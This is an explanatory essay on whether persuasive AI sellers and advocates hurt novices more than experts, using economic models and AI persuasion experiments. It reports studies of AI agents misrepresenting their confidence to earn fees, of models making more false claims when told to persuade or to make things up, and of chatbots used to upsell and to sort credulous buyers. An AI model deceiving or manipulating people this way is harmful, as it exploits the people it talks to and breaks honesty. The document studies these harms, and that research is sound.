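# Persuasive AI and the gap between expert and novice counterparties

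## What it means for the gap to widen

A persuasive AI is a system that someone has instructed or trained to move another person's beliefs, choices or agreed price in a particular direction. Companies use these systems to sell and haggle, and political campaigns reportedly use them to argue. The counterparties, the people these systems try to persuade, differ widely in what they know. Suppose two buyers want the same second-hand camera, and the seller is using an AI agent to negotiate. The first buyer has bought a dozen cameras and knows within twenty dollars what this one usually sells for. When the agent writes that the camera may sell soon, she waits a day. The second buyer has never bought a camera. The only price he knows is the listing price, and he believes the warning. He will probably pay more, even though the agent follows the same instructions with both buyers.

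*FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent much like this one, which Alibaba built for Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace for used goods. Thousands of individual sellers tried it. The agent extracts the buyer's latest offer from the chat, picks a move (propose a price, counter, refuse) and pairs it with a tactic from a fixed list, such as comparing the product with others on the market or creating urgency. The goal is the highest price the buyer will accept. The agent was meant for sellers with little time and little skill at bargaining, so here the AI works for a novice, and the buyer may be a novice too.

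A first-time buyer faces what economists call information asymmetry, in which one side knows something relevant to the deal that the other does not. This problem is much older than AI, and novices (people who know little about the subject) overpaid human sellers too. A finding that novices do badly against an AI seller therefore leaves open the harder question of whether they now do worse, relative to experts, than they did before.

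Voters, consumers and small suppliers face that question in different forms. Voters talk with chatbots that argue for a candidate or a policy, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI is already more persuasive in text than world-class debaters. Consumers deal with shopping assistants and sales chatbots, which can also err in the customer's favour. In *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, Hughes (2026) reported on a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer because it considered the offer too good. Small suppliers sell to much larger buyers, which often never found it worthwhile to bargain with them individually. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of AI bargaining in supply chains, reports that automation makes this bargaining worthwhile and spreads both an agent's gains and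 its systematic errors across transactions.

### Four kinds of expertise

The camera buyer has an advantage because she knows what cameras cost, has haggled before, and recognises a sales line. She may or may not know anything about chatbots. Studies of "expertise" usually measure only one of these things.

Subject knowledge, such as the going price of a camera or how a tariff works, is the most familiar kind. Bargaining experience is practice at making offers, holding out and walking away. Persuasion knowledge is knowing when someone is trying to persuade and how people do it. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) brought that idea into consumer research, arguing that earlier theories had ignored what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics. The model separates three kinds of knowledge that a person brings to a sales pitch. *The influence of prior knowledge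 structures on website attitudes and behavioral intentions* (Manika, Gregory-Smith and Papagiannidis) lists them as topic knowledge, persuasion knowledge and agent knowledge, which is knowledge of the persuader. When the persuader is a machine, agent knowledge has to include some familiarity with AI.

Familiarity with AI has several parts. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a large Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) asked participants separate questions about their AI literacy and their general trust in AI. A person can score high on both, which may put them at a disadvantage when the chatbot works for the seller. Another part is machine fluency, the skill of instructing an AI agent so that it pursues one's own aims, which matters once people send agents to bargain for them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites work by Imas and colleagues (2025)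 in which the results still varied substantially depending on who delegated.

A person can have one of these abilities without another. A retired carpet dealer may see through every sales tactic but never have used a chatbot. The value of one ability can also depend on another. *How the Internet Lowers Prices* (Zettelmeyer, Scott Morton and Silva-Risso, 2006), a study of car buyers from before the AI era, found that information about the specific car saved money for buyers who disliked bargaining but not for those who enjoyed it. A result such as "knowledge did not protect people" therefore holds only for the kind of knowledge the researchers measured, and a quiz about government is very weak evidence of who will overpay for a camera.

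### Moving more, losing more, and a wider gap

People who worry about AI's effect on novices tend to combine three claims, any of which can be true without the others: that novices shift their positions more than experts do, that novices lose more, and that the gap between the two groups is larger than it was before AI.

The claim about movement concerns the persuasion effect, the average change that a persuader causes. That change can benefit the person persuaded. Suppose a shop's chatbot truthfully tells customers that the extended warranty on a cheap kettle is rarely worth buying. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how worthwhile the warranty seems, a novice's rating drops from 70 to 30 and an expert's from 25 to 20. The novice's rating moves eight times as far because he had more to learn, and he is the one who saves money. If the chatbot had praised the warranty instead, a large shift would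 have left him more mistaken. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) lists helping people to quit smoking among the possible good uses of persuasive AI, and scams among the bad ones.

Listeners may be unable to tell whether a shift in their views helped or hurt them. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A researcher has to check the claims to find out.

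People object to manipulation as well as falsehood. Rational persuasion offers honest reasons that a person can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation, as Akbulut and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) use the term, bypasses the person's reasoning or awareness. Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains. An experiment that records only how much people changed their minds counts rational persuasion and manipulation together.

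Measuring loss requires a benchmark. A buyer's loss can be the amount paid above the lowest price the seller would have accepted, and a supplier's can be the margin given up or the contract that fell through. A novice can lose more than an expert even when the AI moves both by the same amount. If the AI seller talks both camera buyers into adding 20 dollars to their offers, but the novice opened 30 dollars higher than the expert, the novice still overpays by 30 dollars more. There is no such price for voters. Akbulut and colleagues count an outcome as harmful only if the change in belief or behaviour runs against the person's own interest, and applying that test to a vote requires first deciding what the voter's interest is. Political experiments can measure movement fairly well, but loss is much harder for them to measure.

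The claim about a wider gap adds a comparison over time:

*change in the gap = (novice loss after AI − novice loss before AI) − (expert loss after AI − expert loss before AI)*

A positive result means that the gap has widened. Here are two invented cases, with losses in dollars per purchase:

| | Novice before | Novice after | Expert before | Expert after | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
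| Case A | 40 | 70 | 10 | 20 | 30 − 10 = +20 |
| Case B | 40 | 55 | 10 | 35 | 15 − 25 = −10 |

The AI seller increases the novice's loss in both cases, but the gap widens only in case A. In case B the expert's loss grows by more than the novice's, perhaps because her old tricks worked on human sellers and do not work on a machine. An experiment that measured only the "after" columns could not tell the two cases apart, because the novice ends up losing more than the expert in both. The formula uses dollars because people pay in dollars, and the choice of unit affects the result. Measured as a ratio, the gap in case A would appear to shrink, since the novice's loss goes from four times the expert's to three and a half times.

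An earlier technology, online car buying, narrowed a gap of this kind. NBER's *Buying a Car on the Internet* (2002), a summary of two studies of new-car sales, concluded that people who lacked information about cars, or who were at a disadvantage in negotiations, gained the most from buying through an online service. One of those studies, *Consumer Information and Discrimination*, found that African-American and Hispanic buyers paid about 2 percent more than other buyers offline, and attributed 65 percent of that premium to differences in such things as income, education and search costs. Online, with similar factors held constant, the premium almost disappeared. The parallel with AI is loose, because the online service gave buyers information and made searching easier, while a persuasive AI seller works for the other side. Still, the case is a good reason not to assume in advance whether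 AI will widen or narrow the gap.

To say that the gap has widened, we also have to specify what the AI replaced. For the camera buyer, it is a human seller. For a small supplier, it may be a standard contract with no negotiation, and for a voter, a television advertisement or a leaflet. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that whether AI leaves citizens better informed depends on what it displaces, and that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading.

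Few studies measure all four losses. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) show how much work a full comparison takes, using a simulated car-rental market where AI models play the customers, their assistants and the sellers. They ran each market with and without the assistants, with the same customers and random events, and tracked spending by customers who received an assistant and by a group who never did. They also counted days on which a customer failed to get a car, since a missed deal costs money too. They let the sellers adjust their prices, which took back about a third of what assisted customers had saved, an effect that a first-day measurement would have missed. No human took part, so the study is more useful as a model for measuring the gap than as evidence about people.

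### How to read the experiments

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to talk with a chatbot and ask for their views before and after. They randomly assign people either to talk with the persuader or to join a control group that doesn't. Apart from luck, the two groups then differ only in whether they talked with the persuader, and the difference between their views afterwards is the persuasion effect. Researchers usually give it in percentage points, or simply points, on a scale from 0 to 100. A rise in average support from 40 to 50 is ten points, although it is also a 25 percent increase.

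The effects reported by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Akbulut and colleagues are not directly comparable, because their control groups did different things. In the Hackenburg study, control participants chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, so the effect is that of the whole persuasive conversation. In the Akbulut study, they read information cards that already favoured one option, so the effect is what a conversation adds to one-sided reading.

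A trait that makes an effect larger or smaller is a moderator, and the question about novices and experts is a question about a moderator. The test subtracts one effect from another:

*(novices who met the AI − novices in the control group) − (experts who met the AI − experts in the control group)*

This has the same form as the gap formula, and it is hard to estimate. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), by the statistician Andrew Gelman, explains why. An interaction is a difference between effects, like this one. Suppose a study has N people, half of them novices, and assigns half of each group to the AI. If individual answers vary with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the average effect (its typical error from chance) is 2σ/√N. The moderator test compares four groups of N/4 instead of two groups of N/2, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice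 as large. Now suppose the difference between novices and experts is half the size of the average effect, which Gelman considers a reasonable default. The ratio of the difference to its standard error is then a quarter of the ratio for the average effect. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, making the two ratios equal takes sixteen times as many people.

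The multiple depends on how strongly the trait matters. With an average effect of ten points, Gelman's three scenarios look like this:

| Novices move | Experts move | Difference | People needed, compared with the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 16 times as many |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 4 times as many |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | the same number |

A study of ordinary size can detect the effect of expertise if it protects people completely, but will usually miss it if the protection is only partial. Experts are also scarce in most samples. If only one participant in ten is an expert, the test needs nearly three times as many people as it would if half were experts.

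Small studies often miss a real difference between experts and novices, and they tend to exaggerate the differences they detect. In Gelman's default case, a study with an 80 percent chance of detecting the average effect has about a 10 percent chance of detecting a difference in effect between two groups, and when it does, it overstates that difference more than threefold on average. A null result from such a study is therefore weak evidence that knowledge makes no difference. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is more informative. If the estimated difference is one point and the interval runs from −3 to +5, knowledge may give real protection or none.

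Another common mistake is to conclude that novices and experts differ because an effect is statistically significant (one that chance alone would seldom produce) among novices but not among experts. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, counts this among the reasons so many interaction studies appear to have worked. The effects might be 6 points for novices and 5 points for experts, with only the first large enough to be significant. Showing that the groups differ requires testing the difference between the two effects.

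According to the same blog, many reported moderators probably come from researchers who try one split of the sample after another until one shows an effect. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers file their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data. Researchers who plan many tests should also correct for the number. Hackenburg and colleagues examined fourteen traits of their listeners. If none of the traits had an effect and the tests were independent, there would be about an even chance of at least one false positive at the usual threshold of one in twenty. Two traits survived the correction, one of them knowledge of the issue. But knowledge was related to the AI's lead over human persuaders, which leaves open whether knowledgeable listeners were persuaded less overall.

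Even a large, preregistered moderator test can't isolate the effect of expertise, because researchers randomly assign only the chatbot. People who know a lot about politics also tend to have more schooling and firmer opinions, and either of those might be what keeps them from changing their minds.

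## How an information advantage turns into money

Economic models avoid this problem because the buyers in a model can differ only in what they know. Economists can then calculate in dollars what that difference costs them, though the modeled buyers are much simpler than real people.

Suppose a seller has a used camera that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one is worth $100 to any buyer, and a bad one is worth $40. The seller knows which it is, and he will accept no less than $80 for a good one or $30 for a bad one. In both cases, some price would leave both buyer and seller better off.

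### Three buyers and one camera

An expert can tell a good camera from a bad one by looking. If she and the seller split the difference, she pays 90 for a good one, gaining 10, and 35 for a bad one, gaining 5.

A sceptical novice can't tell the cameras apart, but he knows that the seller would call any camera good. The cameras are worth 70 to him on average, so he offers at most 70. The owner of a good camera wants 80, so she withdraws it. Anyone who would accept 70 must have a bad camera, and once the novice works this out, he offers no more than 40. He ends up buying only bad cameras, for about 35 each.

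A credulous novice believes the seller and pays 100. Half the time the camera is good and he breaks even. The other half he loses 60, so on average he loses 30.

| Buyer | Price of a good camera | Price of a bad camera | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90 | 35 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 15 |
| Sceptical novice | no sale | 35 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 5 |
| Credulous novice | 100 | 100 | −30 | 45 | 15 |

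The sceptical novice has persuasion knowledge but no subject knowledge. Here, persuasion knowledge saves him 32.50 compared with the credulous novice, while learning to judge cameras would save him only another 5. Scepticism also prevents trades, which eliminates two thirds of the possible gain, and the seller would rather meet an expert than a sceptic. Credulity moves money from the buyer to the seller without reducing the total gain.

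*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) described how good items disappear in this way, with used cars as the example. In its model, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. At any price *p*, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2 and is worth ¾*p* to a buyer, which is less than the price. No car sells, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out, as well as the money that cheated buyers lose. He also saw that expertise could earn a living, since a merchant who can recognise a good camera and guarantee it can buy it for 80 and resell it to a novice for up to 100.

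In this model, AI reduces the effort needed to make an argument. A careful, detailed listing used to take an evening to write, and buyers could treat the effort as a weak sign that the seller had something worth selling. An AI agent can write an equally careful listing for every camera, good or bad. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), a study of written proposals from workers seeking jobs, simulates a market in which AI has made writing effortless and changed nothing else. Every worker can then send a perfectly customised proposal, so the proposals no longer help employers tell the workers apart. A buyer who notices a change like this becomes more sceptical and loses access to some good cameras, so AI-written listings can hurt even buyers who aren't fooled by them.

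### When experts protect novices

Now suppose the seller has only bad cameras, each costing him 30, and must post one price for everybody. Experts will pay 40 and credulous novices will pay 100. If novices make up a share *n* of the buyers, the seller's profit per buyer is:

*at a price of 100: n × (100 − 30) = 70n*

*at a price of 40: 40 − 30 = 10*

The high price is more profitable for the seller only if 70*n* is more than 10, so novices must make up more than one seventh of buyers. Below that share, the seller charges everyone 40, and novices avoid the high price without knowing it.

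*Search and Ripoff Externalities* (Armstrong, 2015), a survey of markets where only some consumers are "savvy", calls this kind of protection a search externality. Its main example is a model by Varian (1980), closely related to earlier work by Salop and Stiglitz (1977). Several sellers offer the same product. Savvy buyers find the cheapest seller and the others choose a shop at random, so a higher price earns a seller more from each random shopper but makes it more likely to lose the savvy ones. Suppose there are two sellers, and the product costs nothing to make and is worth 100 to every buyer. If half the buyers are savvy, the random shoppers pay about 55 on average and the savvy ones about 45. If 90 percent are savvy, those averages fall to about 16 and 9.

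More competition doesn't always help uninformed buyers in this model. If the number of sellers rises and the share of savvy buyers stays the same, savvy buyers pay less and the others pay more, because each seller has a smaller chance of winning the buyers who compare prices and so focuses more on those who don't. A price cap can also leave buyers worse off. In one of Armstrong's examples, rescaled to the same 100 dollars, learning both prices costs a buyer 5 dollars. About 95 percent of buyers pay it, and everyone's total outlay averages around 10. If the government caps the price at 25, comparing no longer saves enough to justify the 5 dollars, so everyone stops comparing and both sellers charge 25.

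This protection depends on sellers charging novices and experts the same price. Armstrong shows that once sellers can charge the two groups separately, savvy buyers pay only the seller's cost, uninformed buyers pay the full monopoly price, and the number of savvy buyers affects neither price. For example, a camera seller who can recognise novices charges them 100 and experts 40, whatever the mix of buyers.

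The harm from this sorting depends on the price beforehand. If novices are 10 percent of buyers, the posted price was 40 and nobody lost anything. After sorting, each novice loses 60, and the gap between novices and experts widens by 60. If novices are half of all buyers, the posted price was already 100 and they were already losing 60. Sorting then leaves the gap unchanged and lets the seller sell to experts too. Sorting therefore does the most damage where novices are rare, because experts had kept the price low in those markets.

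Conversation is a good way for a seller to sort buyers, and the sorting can be profitable even when it is inaccurate. Suppose again that one buyer in ten is a novice, and that 30 percent of novices but only 15 percent of experts ask whether the camera suits beginners. Novices are then 18 percent of the people who ask, which is above the one-seventh threshold. Quoting 100 to everyone who asks therefore earns the seller 12.70 per person instead of 10, even though more than four in five of them are experts, who walk away.

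A seller who haggles may not even need a clue about the buyer. He can open at 100 and come down only for buyers who resist. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), which tests language models at haggling, found that the best-performing sellers did much the same. They opened far above cost and conceded gradually, so buyers paid different prices depending on how hard they resisted, and nearly all possible deals still closed. Bargaining experience protects a buyer here, so a novice who knows nothing about cameras but always refuses the first three offers could do as well as the expert.

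The share of informed buyers needed to protect the rest varies by model. It is six sevenths in the camera example. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (2025) models a seller who meets the same buyer repeatedly and learns from each purchase. The seller aims its prices at naive buyers unless more than about 63 percent of buyers are sophisticated, in which case it switches to a pricing schedule that earns less.

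Informed buyers can also benefit from novices, which Armstrong calls a ripoff externality. Suppose competing shops each pay 30 for a camera, and their chatbots talk novices into buying a worthless protection plan for 20 that costs the shops nothing. Competition drives average profit to zero. If half the customers are novices, the camera sells for 20, so experts pay 20 and novices pay 40 in total. If only a tenth are novices, the camera sells for 28 and a novice pays 48. Teaching some people to refuse the plan helps them, but everyone else then pays more, including the remaining novices. More persuasive chatbots would lower the total price for experts and raise it for novices. If the chatbots could sell the plan for 40 when half the customers are novices, experts would pay 10 and novices 50.

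A firm may also limit how much it exploits naive customers so that they don't start scrutinizing the contract. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (2026) models a monopolist whose customers can see through a contract if they make the mental effort. The monopolist exploits people less deeply when more customers reliably follow their long-run plans. But making it easier to switch away reduces the profit from keeping customers naive, and the monopolist may respond by more aggressively exploiting those who remain naive.

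AI can also help buyers by making prices easier to check. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that AI agents able to search with little effort, or with better information about products, could intensify competition. In Varian's model, random shoppers would become savvy ones, and even people who never used an agent would pay less. This effect is not guaranteed once sellers adjust. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models an AI assistant that picks the best product for each consumer. In one version of the market, the assistant raises consumer surplus and lowers the platform's profit. In another, the outcome depends on which set of prices the sellers settle into.

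### Listening to a biased adviser

The camera seller always wants a higher price, but many persuaders have interests that partly match the listener's. A shop assistant on commission may want you to buy a slightly better camera than you need, but not one you will return next week. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of this situation, which economists call cheap talk because messages are free to send and the listener cannot verify them.

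In the simplest version, the truth is a number ω between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the sender knows it. The receiver chooses an action *a* and wants it to match the truth, so his loss is (*a* − ω)². The sender wants the action to be ω + *b*, where *b* is the sender's bias. For the shop assistant, ω could be how good a camera you need and *b* the size of the upgrade he wants to sell you.

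A credulous receiver does whatever the sender recommends. The sender therefore announces ω + *b*, or 1 when that would go above the top of the scale. The receiver's loss is *b*² over most of the range, and (1 − ω)² for the values near the top, where there is less room to exaggerate. The average is:

*b²(1 − b) + b³/3 = b² − ⅔b³*

This gives about 0.009 at a bias of 0.1 and 0.117 at a bias of 0.4.

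A strategic receiver knows the bias and discounts for it. If he took precise numbers at face value the sender would inflate them, so precise numbers cannot stay believable. Only broad categories such as "low" and "high" can. Let *t* be the boundary between the two. On hearing "low" the receiver chooses the middle of the lower range, *t*/2, and on hearing "high" he chooses (1 + *t*)/2. The categories hold up only if a sender whose truth lies exactly at *t* has no preference between these two actions, which means that his favourite action, *t* + *b*, must lie halfway between them:

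*t + b = t/2 + ¼, so t = ½ − 2b*

At a bias of 0.1, the boundary is 0.3. Guessing the middle of a range of length *L* produces an average squared error of *L*²/12, and the truth falls in that range with probability *L*, so the receiver's expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Each range must be 4*b* longer than the one below it, so three ranges would not fit on the scale. At a bias of 0.4, the formula puts the boundary below zero, so even two ranges do not fit. The receiver then learns nothing, chooses 0.5, and has an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

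| Sender's bias | Credulous receiver's loss | Strategic receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.117 | 0.083 |

The credulous receiver does better than the strategic one until the bias reaches about 0.33. He gets detailed information with a fixed exaggeration added, while the strategic receiver gets vague information that is right on average. When the sender's and receiver's interests are close, the detail helps more than the exaggeration hurts. As the bias grows, the credulous receiver's loss keeps rising, up to a third, but the strategic receiver's loss never exceeds 0.083 because he can always ignore the message and choose the middle.

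These figures use the most informative outcome possible. There is always another outcome, in which the sender babbles and the receiver ignores him. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a result by Chen that supports the usual choice of the most informative outcome. If the population includes a few honest senders and naive receivers, and one further condition holds, only one outcome survives, and it is close to the most informative one.

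AI models given the sender's role have not behaved as the theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) told eight language models the truth, the bias and the payoffs, and asked each to send a message. The models mostly announced the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference. Someone who knows this habit can subtract the bias and recover the truth, while a credulous listener still loses about *b*², so the credulous listener does worse at every bias, even a small one. The expertise that helps here is familiarity with the AI. However, the listener in this study was a statistical program fitted to thousands of messages, and a first-time customer has no comparable data to learn from.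 Hasani Balyani and colleagues also point out that vagueness would not have benefited the sender in their set-up, so the models may behave differently where it does.

Knowing a sender's habits helps less when the messages carry little information. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. A language model was told its true chance of success on each task and could report high or low confidence. It reported high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks that it knew it would probably fail. In simulations, a naive user, who took the reports at face value, lost 68 percent of the gains that an honest agent would have brought. A sophisticated user, who knew exactly how the agent tended to report, still lost about 48 percent, because good and bad prospects came with the same report.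 When all the agents were strategic but nearly three quarters or more were competent, the naive user did better than a sophisticated user who had misjudged the agents.

### When the audience includes believers

Unlike the advisers discussed so far, who each spoke to one kind of listener, a stock analyst or an advertiser speaks to everyone at once. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) examines what happens when some of the audience believe every word and the sender cares only about the average response.

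Suppose an analyst knows that a share is worth 50 dollars and wants investors to value it at 55 on average. If half the investors are credulous, he announces 60. They believe him, the strategic investors see through the inflation and value the share at 50, and the average is 55. If only one investor in ten is credulous, he has to announce 100 for the same average. In general he announces the true value plus *b*/α, where *b* is how far above the true value he wants the average to be and α is the credulous share of investors, so each credulous investor is misled by a larger amount when there are fewer of them.

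When cameras had a single posted price, a large number of experts protected novices. Here a large number of experts makes things worse for each novice, because the sender has to exaggerate more to move the average. This result assumes that credulous listeners will believe any claim, however large, but real investors would presumably doubt claims above some figure. Kartik and colleagues find that the sender also inflates messages to listeners who partly discount them. If the scale has a maximum, however, the sender can no longer reveal everything through inflated messages.

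Sending a message already takes no effort in these models, so making arguments easier to produce changes nothing. Sorting listeners and talking to each one privately changes a good deal. It helps credulous clients and hurts strategic ones, which narrows the gap between them, the opposite of what happens in the camera market. An analyst's chatbot that recognises a credulous client can tell him 55, and he is then wrong by 5 dollars instead of 50. A strategic client, whom the chatbot also recognises, no longer benefits from getting the same message as credulous clients, so she learns only something vague, as in the cheap-talk model. The two markets differ because the analyst wants the client to reach a particular valuation, while the camera seller wants as much money as he can get.

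### Services that buyers can't judge afterwards

The credulous camera buyer finds out that his camera is bad, but buyers of some services may never learn whether they needed what they paid for. Economists call these services credence goods, and the usual examples are medical treatment, legal advice and repairs.

Suppose a broken camera is equally likely to need a cleaning or a new shutter, and a new shutter would also fix a camera that only needed cleaning. A cleaning costs the shop 10 and sells for 30, a profit of 20. A new shutter costs the shop 40 and sells for 80, a profit of 40. An expert customer who knows what is wrong pays 55 on average. The shop tells a novice he needs a new shutter every time, so he pays 80 and overpays by 25 on average. He has no reason to complain because his camera works again.

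Buying more often doesn't help the customer, because each repair looks like a success. Prices that earn the shop the same profit on both jobs can help. If it charged 40 for the cleaning and 70 for the shutter, it would earn 30 on either and have no reason to recommend the wrong one. That works only if the customer can tell which job the shop did. Otherwise it can clean the camera, bill him for a shutter and earn 60. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), an experimental study of AI in markets for expert services, notes that experts in these markets regularly defraud or overcharge consumers, and that this keeps some consumers away, as scepticism did in the camera market.

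AI changes what a buyer pays to check a recommendation. If the shop always recommends the shutter, a reliable second opinion saves the novice 50 dollars half the time, so it is worth up to 25 dollars to him. Another shop might charge 30 dollars to inspect the camera, while a chatbot might charge almost nothing. But the chatbot has to rely on the customer's description, and an expert will probably describe the fault better than a novice can. According to the study, AI models in these markets mostly supply the expert service, which is the shop's role in this example.

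### Why sellers should disclose everything, and when they don't

Sellers can often prove what they say, which the models so far did not allow. The owner of a good camera, for example, could show a repair record or let the buyer take test shots. Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), studied sellers who can stay silent but cannot lie. They concluded that these sellers should end up disclosing everything, which is known as the unravelling result.

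Suppose cameras come in four equally common grades, worth 100, 80, 60 and 40, and every seller can prove his grade at no cost. If no seller does, buyers will pay the average, 70. The sellers of the 100 and 80 cameras can get more by proving their grades, so they do. That leaves only the 60 and 40 cameras unproven, and buyers will pay 50 for one of those. The sellers of the 60 cameras then do better by proving their grade too. Buyers now know every grade, because any camera still unproven must be a 40. In the two-grade market, such proof would also solve Akerlof's problem, because a sceptical novice could see it and safely buy a good camera.

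Each step requires buyers to treat a seller's silence as bad news. A novice who sees no repair record may not know that repair records exist. If he assumes that a camera without one is average and pays 70, the sellers of the 60 and 40 cameras have an incentive to stay quiet, and he overpays by 10 or 30. The experts around him can't prevent this if a seller can deal with him separately.

Proof may also be costly to provide or hard for buyers to understand. In the usual models, a higher cost of disclosure means less of it. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), a model of firms and investors, finds that a higher cost can go together with more disclosure when investors interpret disclosures imperfectly and expect nearly every firm to disclose. Investors then learn little from a disclosure and a lot from a firm's silence.

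AI should make checking easier here, since a buyer can ask an assistant which documents a seller ought to have shown. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) explains why this may not be enough. Before a disclosure can affect a decision, an investor has to know that it exists, obtain it and work it into a judgment. AI makes a disclosure easy to find, but if using it stays hard, people will increasingly have the relevant fact in front of them and fail to act on it. Something similar may explain why standard "Sponsored" labels did not make a chatbot's persuasion apparent to shoppers in an experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). Buyers may also find it harder to notice what an AI seller leaves out, because the AI can always bring up another topic.

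Checking claims has a cost even for AI buyers. *Verification Required* (2026) pits AI persuaders against AI receivers who can pay to verify claims. Making claims harder to verify shifted the advantage to the persuader and made receivers more pessimistic. The agent with the best overall record tended to overspend on verification as the receiver.

Forcing sellers to reveal more does not help all buyers equally either. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026) models a platform that must reveal how its algorithm chooses which products to display. If consumers doubt that new products are any good, transparency helps everyone. If they are moderately optimistic and learning about a product is difficult, transparency helps those who can search easily and harms those who can't. If learning is easy, it harms both groups. If the platform must also be open about its product recommendations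 and advice, consumers end up as well off as they were when the algorithm was secret.

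## Why a listener's knowledge should matter

The listeners in these economic models judge a message by what it reveals about the sender's interests, so ten arguments for the same price would persuade them no more than one would. Real people do respond to the number of arguments. The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that AI persuades mainly by supplying many factual claims. To resist it, a listener would probably need to know enough to assess those claims.

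### Persuasion by volume

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly varied the model's instructions. An instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that campaigners regard well did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values.

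Across the different instructions, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Giving the model information about the listener, such as their age, politics and reasons for their current view, added less than half a point on average. A camera seller can profit a lot from recognising a novice and raising the price, but these persuaders gained little from tailoring their arguments.

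About 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time when told to supply information, and 78 percent of the time under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. A listener who could spot every false claim might therefore still change her mind because of the true ones, which a persuader can select to favour one side.

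Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with people who persuade competitively or professionally, in 18,978 text conversations. They recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them for about eight hours of research each. The AI still moved listeners 6 points further. Next, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The debaters improved only slightly, and they matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person.

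| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted AI about 12. Professional fundraisers did no better than the debaters. The fundraisers trailed the AI by 5.9 points on political issues. When they and the AI tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by 7.

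Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell why the number of claims matters, and the possible reasons have different implications for experts. Each claim may add a little to the case, which would help less with an expert who has heard most of them before. A longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular listener finds convincing, and an expert may be as open to a good new argument as anyone. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Chaiken (1980) distinguished persuasion through simple rules of thumb like this from persuasion through careful study of the message. An expert is better equipped to study the message carefully, but may not do so.

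### How sure the listener already is

Imagine that a shop's chatbot is selling two customers an extended warranty on a washing machine. Both customers think there is a 40 percent chance that the machine will need a repair within five years. The chatbot puts the chance at 60 percent. One customer has repaired washing machines for years, while the other is guessing. Bayes' rule, the standard method for combining an existing belief with new evidence, gives the share of the distance that each should move. If errors follow the usual bell curve, it is:

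*weight on the message = prior variance / (prior variance + message variance)*

A variance is the square of a typical error. If the novice's guesses are typically off by 20 points and the expert's by 5, their prior variances are 400 and 25. Both expect a claim like the chatbot's to be off by 10 points, so the message variance is 100. The novice's weight is 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8, so he moves 16 of the 20 points, to 56 percent. The expert's weight is 25/(25 + 100), or 0.2, so she moves 4 points, to 44 percent.

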